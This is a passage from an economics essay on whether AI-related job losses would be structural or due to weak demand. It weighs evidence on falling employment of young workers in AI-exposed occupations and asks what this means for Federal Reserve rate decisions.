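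The replies about demand are more relevant to interest rates. Krugman accepted that people hurt by AI would spend less, but argued that lower prices would leave everyone else with more money to spend. He saw "no reason to believe" that disrupting part of the economy would reduce demand overall. Citadel Securities added that profits do not disappear, since firms and their owners reinvest, distribute or spend them, or pay taxes on them. If measured output is rising, someone must be buying it. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quoted a blunter reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, who said that "very little is based on sound macroeconomics".

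The accounting point is a good answer to a story in which output soars while spending collapses, but it does not answer the milder objection to Cook. In the Okun example, output and spending both grow by 3 percent, as the accounts require, and unemployment still rises because the economy could have grown by 4 percent. Krugman's reply has a similar gap, because even if total demand does not fall, it may grow too slowly to employ the people AI has displaced.

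Axios also questioned the assumption that Washington would not respond aggressively to such a rise in unemployment. An aggressive response would obviously include rate cuts. If the Citrini scenario is implausible partly because the Federal Reserve would cut rates, those cuts must be able to prevent or reverse at least some of the unemployment AI causes.

### Where the lost wages go

Citrini's memo describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its staff lose $30 million in pay. Half of that goes to the AI supplier, and the company saves the other half. The effect on total spending depends on who receives the money and how much of it they spend.

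Suppose the workers spent 90 cents of each dollar they earned, so their spending falls by $27 million, and the AI supplier spends everything it receives on American goods and services, except where the table shows otherwise. The figures cover only the first round of effects.

| What happens to the money | New spending by others | Net change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Owners keep the $15 million saving and spend 40 cents of each dollar | $21 million | −$6 million |
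| The company cuts its prices by $15 million, and customers spend 90 cents of each dollar they save | $28.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Owners keep the saving, and the AI supplier borrows another $10 million for a data center | $31 million | +$4 million |
| Owners keep the saving, and half of the supplier's spending goes on imported chips | $13.5 million | −$13.5 million |

Krugman's argument corresponds to the second row and Cook's view of the current boom to the third. In both, spending rises, but not by nearly enough to re-employ everyone at once. The workers earned $30 million, so other employers would need at least that much in extra sales to hire them all at their old pay. New hires would create some of those sales by spending their wages, and a rate cut is one possible source of the rest.

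Krugman allowed one exception to his argument. If the people or firms that lose from AI carry a lot of debt, they may have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but Citrini's worry about mortgages depends on it, since a household that loses most of its income still owes the same payment each month.

Research on the pandemic explains why the concentration of losses matters. Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, studied when a loss of supply can reduce demand by more than it reduces supply. When restaurants closed, for example, waiters lost their whole income and stopped buying clothes, while customers did not necessarily switch their restaurant spending to clothes. They proved that demand cannot fall by more than supply in an economy with a single sector, even if some consumers cannot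 borrow. It can with several sectors, because shutting half of them completely is different from halving output in all of them.

AI increases supply, so their result does not apply to it directly. A software company that replaces its programmers still sells software, perhaps at a lower price, whereas a closed restaurant sells nothing. But the effect of concentrated losses on people who cannot borrow to keep up their spending still applies. Most households could adjust if AI cut everyone's pay by 2 percent, but if it eliminated all the pay of 2 percent of households, many of those would have to stop buying whatever they could do without.

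Firms may not slow automation even if they can see the damage coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but shares the lost sales with its rivals. In the paper's example, AI does a $100,000 job for $30,000, and the layoff costs the industry $35,000 in sales. With ten firms, the one that automates saves $70,000 but loses only $3,500 in sales. When there are very many firms, they replace twice as many workers as would maximize their combined profits.

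The model is about missing demand, but it does not support rate cuts. In its basic version, each firm's output is fixed, so more spending from outside the industry only raises prices, which is the outcome Cook fears. But this result follows from the assumption of fixed output, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did not test monetary policy. If lower interest rates helped displaced workers find jobs in other industries, they would restore some of those workers' spending and reduce the shortfall in demand.

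### When Cook is right and when her critics are

At the spending rates in the table, each percentage point of national income that moves from workers to owners reduces consumption by half a percent of national income. AI investment was about $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, in February 2026, according to Citadel Securities. If all of that were extra spending on American goods and services, it would offset a 4-point fall in labor's share. Some of it pays for imported chips or replaces other investment, so the fall it could offset is smaller.

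Strong demand is a reason to side with Cook for now. She said in February that AI investment was contributing to it, and Citadel Securities thought data centers were already increasing construction hiring. While investment keeps growing and rising share prices encourage well-off households to spend, total spending can match or exceed what the economy can produce. A programmer who loses her job in those conditions may be structurally unemployed, and a rate cut would worsen the existing shortage of builders and electricity.

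But investment must keep rising to add to growth. If firms spend $650 billion on AI every year, demand stays higher than it would be without AI, but the spending no longer makes demand grow. Meanwhile, labor's share of income could keep falling. Cook's second point about monetary policy supports part of the case against her first. She said that a shift of income toward well-off consumers could lower the neutral interest rate. If it did, a policy rate that used to be about right would hold spending back, and the FOMC would have to cut just to stop unemployment rising.

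High earners could also lose out. Chen notes that the top fifth of earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending and hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI. In Chen's stress test, rapid AI adoption without a policy response reduces consumption by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with a fall of 5 percent in the 2007–09 recession. But well-off households usually have savings to draw on, so their spending may fall by less than their income.

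The typical simulation in that paper has a benign outcome. A crisis occurs only if adoption is fast, lost sales strongly drive further automation, and losses are concentrated among big spenders. Chen's threshold for a crisis deserves little weight because the formula in its proof implies that stronger displacement makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the stated conclusion. The paper is more useful for identifying the conditions for a crisis than for estimating the risk.

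*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fits Cook's account better, because its displaced workers are unemployed as a result of having to look for jobs in other occupations. Under modest change, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But labor's share of income also falls from 60 to 45 percent. At the spending rates above, that would cut consumption by 7.5 percent of national income, so even a mainly structural disruption could cause a large shortage of demand unless investment rose enough to fill the gap.

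Unemployment that rate cuts can reduce may exist alongside unemployment that they cannot. Baqaee and Farhi show in *Supply and Demand in Disaggregated Keynesian Economies* how the pandemic could produce labor shortages in some parts of the economy and idle workers in others. An AI boom might do the same. A rate cut would then create jobs where workers were idle, though it would also raise prices where they were scarce.

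### How waiting could make unemployment permanent

Cook was most concerned about cutting rates when unemployment was structural. The opposite mistake, failing to cut rates when unemployment is cyclical, may be harder to undo because a temporary rise in unemployment can become lasting, a process called hysteresis. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers made the idea prominent in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986), after unemployment in much of western Europe rose in the 1970s and then stayed high.

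Someone who loses a job in a slump may be able to return to similar work after three months, but after two years their skills are out of date, former colleagues have moved on, and employers may take the gap as a bad sign. Blanchard and Summers put more weight on wage bargaining. Workers who still have jobs negotiate pay that suits them, which can leave employers with little reason to hire the unemployed. AI could speed up the loss of skills, since software may change an accountant's job again during two years out of work.

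Suppose that in case A the FOMC mistakes the 2-point increase for structural unemployment and leaves rates alone, and after several years a quarter of the increase has become permanent. The natural rate would then be 4.8 percent instead of 4.3. Officials might later conclude from this structural unemployment that they had been right, although their decision had helped create it.

Business closures can do similar damage. Guerrieri and colleagues argued in the 2020 version of their paper that rate cuts could have unusually large effects in a crisis by keeping firms from closing, provided rates were not already near zero. A business that survives a temporary fall in sales can rehire when customers return, but if it closes, its workers depend on someone else starting a new one. However, rate cuts would also keep open some firms that AI had made obsolete, delaying workers' move into growing industries.

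The American evidence is less alarming than the European. Hall and Kudlyak found that the natural rate of unemployment fell along with actual unemployment after 2009, which suggests that a long recovery can undo much of the harm. This is evidence against permanent damage, but it also supports keeping the recovery going. The fall in young women's employment after telephone cutovers in the cities where the Depression was worst supports the same policy.

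When inflation is near 2 percent and a mistaken rate cut would do little harm, hysteresis makes wrongly delaying a cut the worse error. Hysteresis does not justify every cut, though, because high inflation can become entrenched too.

### More jobs, but not the old ones

A successful rate cut could bring unemployment back to 4.3 percent without restoring the occupations AI had replaced. The product manager in Citrini's memo counts as employed while she drives for Uber. Lower rates might help her find a better job, but perhaps not in software, because they also make it cheaper to finance the computers that do her old work.

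*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI agents competing with people for vacancies. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when falling prices lead customers to buy only a little more, but almost nothing when they buy much more. In both cases, AI ends up doing about a third of the work. These results show that strong demand can keep people employed alongside AI without restoring the work they used to do. The simulation varies how strongly customers respond to prices but does not vary interest rates, so it cannot measure the effect of a rate cut.

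## Whether AI has begun to raise unemployment

Unemployment in the United States has fallen from 4.3 percent when Cook spoke in Washington to 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the overall rise she warned of has not appeared. The best evidence of harm is that employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this cutback AI has caused. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Lower rates could help these young people if high rates kept them out of work, but if AI did, their unemployment may be an early case of what Cook warned about.

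### Strong growth and lower unemployment

The unemployment rate rose from a low of 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.6 percent by November 2025, according to Haver Analytics. AI spread through many offices in those years, but high interest rates were also slowing the economy. Unemployment then fell to 4.3 percent in April 2026, 4.2 percent in June and 4.1 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

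Cook's scenario combines strong growth with rising unemployment. Growth was strong in the third quarter, when output rose at a 4.3 percent annual rate, as Axios reported in November. But unemployment was 4.2 percent both in June, before the quarter began, and in September, when it ended.

Hiring has still been weak. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month in the year before October and shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. A single month means little, because a monthly change has to exceed about 122,000 to be statistically significant. Unemployment fell in November only because about 178,000 people left the labor force.

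Cook had warned that participation might fall too, and it has, from 62.5 percent in November 2025 to 61.8 percent a year later, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That is a drop of about 1.9 million people in an adult population of 276 million. If all of them were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1 percent instead of 4.0.

That figure is an upper limit, and probably much too high. Participation changed little between January and October, so most of the drop had happened by January, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates each year. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in measurement. Retirement and lower immigration also reduce participation, independently of AI.

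Rainey found that economists read the November report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because he thought nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas expected slow job growth to become normal while productivity accounted for more of the economy's growth.

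Husby's description is the closest to Cook's. In the earlier arithmetic, fast productivity growth reduces employment without raising unemployment if the labor force shrinks at the same pace. The labor force has shrunk by 1 million, or about 0.6 percent, over the past year, though new population estimates may also account for part of that decline. Lower immigration may therefore have hidden some of AI's effect on the unemployment rate. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the November report hard to reconcile with other indicators and still expected the FOMC to raise interest rates.

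### Coders, graduates and layoffs

Cook's leading example in February was weaker demand for coders. Job postings for software developers fell markedly in 2022 and 2023, when technology companies were also undoing their pandemic hiring, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026). Unemployment claims among computing and mathematical workers began rising before ChatGPT's release. They later leveled off or fell in most states, but in a few, including California and Washington, they rose after the release. Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

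The most recent job figures are mixed. The information sector, which includes software publishers, film and telecommunications, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Professional, scientific and technical services, which include computer consultants, lawyers and accountants, gained 33,000 in October alone. If AI were already replacing office workers in large numbers, professional services should be among the first sectors to shrink.

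Cook said unemployment among graduates had risen "at a time when" some employers were using AI for tasks that entry-level workers used to do, but she did not claim that AI caused the rise. Employers were also hiring few people of any kind. In July she said that this had made finding work harder for first-time job seekers in particular, and she attributed the weak hiring to structural factors and slower population growth, according to ANI's *Fed's Cook* (2026).

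In October 2026, people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree still had a lower unemployment rate (2.6 percent) than everyone in that age group (3.4 percent). But the comparison leaves out most new graduates, the people Cook was talking about, because they are under 25.

Layoffs remain subdued, as they were when she spoke. In October, about 3.2 million people, or 1.9 percent of the labor force, were unemployed because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the rate at which workers leave their employers, voluntarily or not, has fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages, whether or not AI can do much of their work. The paper cites one partial exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California.

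Low layoffs are weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because a firm that uses AI for junior work can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off.

### The missing young workers

The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the most detailed evidence that this is happening. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so that changes in ADP's client list aren't mistaken for changes in employment. These firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

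Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. AI has therefore not caused widespread job losses in these records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent between 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

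Older workers in the same occupations had no such shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. This makes it less likely that a slump in demand for software or accounting explains the shortfall, because a slump should have hurt experienced staff too, unless firms responded only by cutting recruitment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. Software can apply the rules for recording an invoice as well as a new bookkeeper can, but an experienced bookkeeper also knows which customers pay late and which figures look wrong. Occupations that depend heavily on formal knowledge have had slower growth in entry-level jobs, but most of them also require a degree, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

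Data on how people use AI provide a more direct test. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. For each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ) of such use, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect faded with age. There was no similar decline in occupations where people mostly work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations.

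None of this proves that AI caused the shortfall, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked whether the shortfall persists among otherwise similar occupations. The table shows their results for the most exposed group of occupations relative to the least exposed, at firms they could follow from 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95 percent confidence interval |
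|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9 and leaving it only marginally significant. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, so employers may have become less willing to hire graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people acquire at college, allowing for education also removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. Since nobody knows how much each explanation contributes, the range from 9 to 18 points is a fairer result than either number.

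ADP's clients may also differ from the country's employers as a whole. They are larger than most firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large national survey, the American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. Their results differ in education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others.

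Some young people who once would have joined a bank or a software firm may therefore have found office work in a hospital or a school. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains part of the disagreement. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar had earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the smaller monthly household survey. However, the monthly survey reaches too few young people in each occupation to settle the question.

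On whether AI is behind the shortfall, the three economists wrote in their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### What happens at firms that adopt AI

An occupation can be exposed to AI without anyone in it using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) avoid this problem in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by comparing firms that have adopted generative AI with firms that have not. The May 2026 version uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

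Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had long been growing faster at adopters and continued to do so. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring, as in the ADP records. Adopters also advertised fewer junior jobs, which suggests that they wanted fewer juniors and had not simply failed to find them.

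The decline started within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think managers may have stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If the managers overestimated AI, hiring could recover. But an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

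Hosseini and Lichtinger also measured the decline from the date of each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference in the two years before. This timing makes the decline harder to attribute to an event that affected every firm in 2023. But firms may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to cut costs, which might have reduced junior hiring anyway.

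A comparison between firms also does not measure the change in total junior employment. If a bank that uses AI turns down a graduate and a smaller firm without AI hires her, the gap in junior employment between adopters and other firms widens, although nobody is out of work. Even if other firms had made up for none of the missing jobs, a 9 percent fall at firms with 16 percent of all jobs would be about 1.4 percent of junior jobs, assuming that juniors are as common at adopters as elsewhere.

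Firms may also create jobs in one department while cutting them in another. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe a study of American firms from 2010 to 2023, in which Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that firms needed less labor for work exposed to AI. But the same firms became more productive and expanded elsewhere, so their total headcount changed little. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, when AI could do far less.

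Evidence from Denmark is the most reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that they found effects on both very close to zero, even though workplaces had reorganized tasks and created some new jobs around AI. Frank and colleagues report that in a later round of Danish data, nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that encouraged it, still with no measurable effect on earnings.

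Records of employed people don't show what happened to applicants who were never hired. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also examined early-career employment in Denmark, which had fallen, and concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason. Employment among young people can evidently fall for other reasons in the years after ChatGPT's release, which weakens any argument that relies on timing alone to blame AI for a similar decline in the United States.

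AI should affect freelancers early because clients can replace them from one day to the next. In the four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Another study the report cites found that demand for writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent. However, freelance platforms account for a small part of all employment.

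### Interest rates and the other suspects

Frank and colleagues make the best case that interest rates caused much of the harm to workers in AI-exposed occupations. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, broken down by state and by 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed occupations are normally 20 to 80 percent less likely to be claiming benefits than workers in the least exposed ones. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have started the change. The gap disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

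They then tested whether the Federal Reserve's policy rate could account for the change. At a policy rate of 5 percent, their model predicts most of the lost advantage. Once they accounted for the policy rate, adding ChatGPT's release to the model barely improved its ability to explain the claims. When they left interest rates out, the same data seemed to show a large effect of ChatGPT. The same error could affect any study that compares exposed workers before and after November 2022.

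A rise in interest rates usually hits builders first, but office jobs are also very sensitive to rates. Many software firms depend on investors' money until they make a profit, and investors pay less for distant profits when they can earn 5 percent safely. Mortgage lenders and estate agents also need fewer office staff when fewer people buy houses.

Unemployment insurance data leave out most people who have never had a job, however, because they usually cannot claim it. To cover graduates, Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to start in a job exposed to AI, but this difference appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster and started on higher pay, which would be surprising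 if AI had made their skills worthless. But the job records end in December 2024 and exclude people who had found no job within three years.

In the Stanford table, allowing for interest rates leaves the gap unchanged. But this check is limited because its measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods. Hosseini and Lichtinger separately tested whether junior staff at firms that adopted AI normally suffer more than others when the Federal Reserve surprises markets, and found no sign that they do.

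The period after interest rates fell is more informative. The policy rate dropped from above 5 percent in the summer of 2024 to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent by December 2025. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, when it should have begun to shrink if high rates were the whole explanation. Rate cuts can take more than a year to affect hiring, so this evidence is incomplete. Still, interest rates seem to explain much of what went wrong in 2022 and 2023 but little of the widening since then.

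The end of the pandemic hiring boom also explains only part of the decline. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people who could work from home kept their jobs. Their employment relative to the least exposed group rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

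A change in US tax law also took effect in 2022. Firms could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they paid for it, which made programmers more expensive to employ. This might explain part of the weak demand for coders, which Cook uses as an example. It cannot explain much of the wider pattern, because the gap for young workers is about the same size when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

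Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for weak junior hiring. A beginner learns less from colleagues who are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the link mostly remained, even when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The two teams used different data, which may be the only reason they disagree.

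Lower immigration helps explain slow payroll growth, but it doesn't explain why a 23-year-old in customer service would fare worse than one in construction.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are also weak evidence of AI's effect. Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs they made to cut costs or correct earlier overhiring, which critics call "AI washing". Managers have a motive to exaggerate AI's role because investors may react better to a firm that is automating than to one that is short of customers.

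### How much of national unemployment this could be

The Stanford figures give a rough upper limit on how much AI has raised unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and in 2022, 57 percent of them were in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment in those jobs was short by 21 percent of its starting level. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 1.2 percent of all jobs, or 2 million nationwide. If AI had caused the whole shortfall and everyone affected were unemployed, it would have added about 1.2 points to the unemployment rate.

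The true figure is almost certainly much lower. Many of these young people took other jobs or stayed in education, and some of the shortfall has other causes. The gap was also only a sixth as large in the American Community Survey as in the ADP records. Scaling the estimate down by that factor alone leaves 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people. The household survey behind the unemployment rate cannot reliably detect a monthly change in employment of less than about 650,000. An effect of this size could therefore be real without showing up in any month's jobs report, especially while data-center construction and a smaller labor force are pushing unemployment down.

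The Stanford results fit Cook's September assessment, which Irwin reported, that evidence of widespread disruption was limited, if "widespread" is read literally. A 19 percent shortfall is severe for the people it affects, even if they are too few to change the national unemployment rate.

Most of this research describes the effects of AI that was weaker than what firms can buy now. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024, or about sixteenfold a year. Their unemployment records stop in October 2025, and the résumés that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied stop earlier that year. The ADP records run to June 2026, when the shortfall among young workers was still growing.

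## How to tell structural unemployment from a shortage of demand

If unemployment rose during an AI boom, the FOMC would have to judge how much of the rise was structural while unemployment was still rising. Cook's conclusion holds only if most of the rise was structural. Economists have several indicators for separating structural from cyclical unemployment, but each can be misleading, and the underlying figures are often revised. In early November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put September's job growth at 60,000. A month later it cut the figure to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily.

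### Signs of each kind of unemployment

Economists usually look first at vacancies. The Beveridge curve plots vacancies against unemployment. In a slump, firms post fewer vacancies as unemployment rises, so the economy moves down along the curve. If job seekers' skills fit the vacancies less well than before, unemployment rises while vacancies stay high, and the curve shifts outward. Suppose an economy starts with 7 million vacancies and 7 million unemployed people. A slump might raise unemployment to 10 million and cut vacancies to 5 million, while mismatch might raise unemployment to 10 million and leave vacancies at 7 million.

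| Indicator | Shortage of demand | Structural change |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall as unemployment rises | Stay high as unemployment rises |
| Wage growth | Slows in most occupations | Holds up overall, and quickens where workers are scarce |
| Inflation | Tends to fall | Stays steady, or rises if the central bank adds to spending |
| Job losses | Affect most industries and regions | Affect some occupations while employers in others struggle to hire |
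| Length of unemployment | Everyone takes longer to find work | Displaced workers take much longer, others about as long as before |

Wage growth and inflation are the most direct evidence of the natural rate of unemployment. If unemployment stayed at 6 percent for two years and neither wage growth nor inflation slowed, the natural rate would probably be near 6 percent. But an official who waits two years for that evidence has in effect decided to leave interest rates alone, and a tariff or an oil shock may have moved prices in the meantime.

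### How AI could blur the signals

AI could make structural unemployment look cyclical. If enough firms shrink by not replacing staff who leave, like the insurer with its claims clerks, vacancies fall and unemployment rises as they would in a slump, even though layoffs are low and sales have held up.

The Beveridge curve would still be a fair guide in one sense, because a rate cut can reduce unemployment, whatever its cause, if the unemployed can fill the vacancies that extra spending creates. But while few firms are hiring, nobody can tell whether the unemployed could fill those vacancies. Any mismatch would appear only after the cut, for example if builders advertised for electricians but the applicants were former claims clerks.

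AI also makes it easy to advertise a job and to apply for hundreds of them. Firms may keep advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and take longer to sort through applications. That would push the curve outward even if workers' skills had not changed.

Average pay could mislead in either direction. AI that competes with workers can lower their pay even when the economy has no slack, and an official might mistake this for weak demand. But average pay rises when firms employ fewer beginners. If a firm employs 90 experienced people at $40 an hour and 10 beginners at $25, the average is $38.50. If it stops replacing beginners who leave and only five remain, the average rises 1.8 percent, to about $39.20, without anyone getting a raise.

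Inflation has too many other causes, including data centers, to be a quick way of telling structural unemployment from weak demand. The spread of job losses is ambiguous too. AI can do some of the work in most industries, so it could cause the widespread losses that economists normally associate with weak demand. The length of unemployment could also be misleading, because measured spells could get shorter as displacement got worse if more people gave up looking for work.

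Comparing groups of workers is more informative. If AI is the cause, vacancies and pay should weaken for claims clerks but not for electricians, and young applicants should suffer before experienced staff. The payroll research on young workers found much of that pattern, but high interest rates also hurt many office industries, so the comparison can't establish the cause with certainty.

### Construction workers and factory jobs in 2010

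The closest precedent is the argument over unemployment after the recession of 2007–09. In August 2010, when unemployment was 9.5 percent, Minneapolis Fed president Narayana Kocherlakota argued in a speech, published as *Inside the FOMC*, that much of it came from a mismatch between workers and jobs. He pointed out that the job openings rate had risen by about 20 percent in a year, which should have lowered unemployment, but unemployment had risen slightly.

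From late 2000 to June 2008, the relationship between vacancies and unemployment was stable. Kocherlakota calculated that if it had still held, the openings rate of 2.2 percent would have corresponded to unemployment of about 6.5 percent. He attributed the other 3 percentage points to mismatch. He said low interest rates had given factories a reason to hire, but the Federal Reserve could not "transform construction workers into manufacturing workers".

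Cook's reasoning in 2026 is very similar, with programmers in place of construction workers. But Kocherlakota was less cautious than she is. He said mismatch accounted for most of the existing unemployment, although 3 points is less than a third of the 9.5 percent rate. It was about two-thirds of the increase since December 2007, when unemployment had been 5 percent. He also attributed the entire shift in the curve to mismatch, but other things can shift it. Inflation was about 1 percent, half the Federal Reserve's target, so there was little sign that employers were running out of people to hire.

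He acted on this view in August and September 2011, when he and two other regional bank presidents dissented from the FOMC's decisions to ease policy further (Beckner 2012).

### Bernanke's reply to the business economists

In March 2012, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke discussed this question in a speech to the National Association for Business Economics, the group Cook would address 14 years later. Unemployment was 8.3 percent, and more than 40 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for over six months, compared with a peak of about 25 percent in the severe recession of 1981–82. In *Recent Developments in the Labor Market*, Bernanke (2012) concluded that weak demand was probably the main cause and that low interest rates should therefore help.

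His best evidence was that the chances of finding work had fallen in roughly the same proportion for the long-term unemployed as for people who had just lost a job. Before the fall, between 1994 and 2007, a little over a third of people who had been unemployed for up to four weeks found a job within the next month, compared with about a sixth of those unemployed for more than 27 weeks. If obsolete skills had been behind the rise in long-term unemployment, the chances of the long-term unemployed should have fallen much further than those of people who had just lost a job.

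Bernanke also argued that if mismatch had been causing high unemployment, some industries and regions would have been short of workers. Employers in the upper Midwest were short of workers during the energy boom there, but demand for labor was weak almost everywhere else.

He accepted that the Beveridge curve had shifted outward, but it had also shifted outward around the recessions of 1973–75 and 1981–82, and both times it shifted back as the economy recovered. Layoffs raise unemployment quickly, while vacancies adjust slowly. Extended unemployment benefits keep some people looking for work who would otherwise stop, and employers who are in no hurry can wait for an ideal candidate. These effects would fade in a recovery, but a construction worker's lack of factory skills might not.

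Bernanke acknowledged that he might be wrong, in which case he said policies to support demand could do less and training would matter more. He also warned that too slow a recovery could lead to hysteresis, in which cyclical unemployment becomes structural.

### Measuring the hires lost to mismatch

Bernanke cited early work by four economists who went on to produce a more direct measure. Sahin, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, asked how many more people would find jobs each month if the unemployed could move freely to the occupations, industries or places with the best prospects. Their mismatch index is the share of hires lost because people are searching in the wrong ones. In its simplest form, with vacancies and job seekers equally important in producing hires, it is:

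mismatch index = 1 − the sum, over all occupations, of √(share of vacancies × share of job seekers)

Suppose an economy has two occupations, and 80 percent of job seekers are programmers and 20 percent are electricians. If vacancies are split the same way, the index is zero. If 80 percent of vacancies are instead for electricians, the sum is √(0.2 × 0.8) + √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.8, and the index is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of possible hires do not happen. Cutting the share of unemployed people who find work each month by a fifth, from 25 to 20 percent, raises unemployment from 4.3 to 5.3 percent in the earlier calculation. Unemployment would rise further as more people competed for each vacancy.

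The index depends only on shares. If a slump halves vacancies in both occupations, unemployment rises but the index doesn't change, so it separates mismatch from weak demand.

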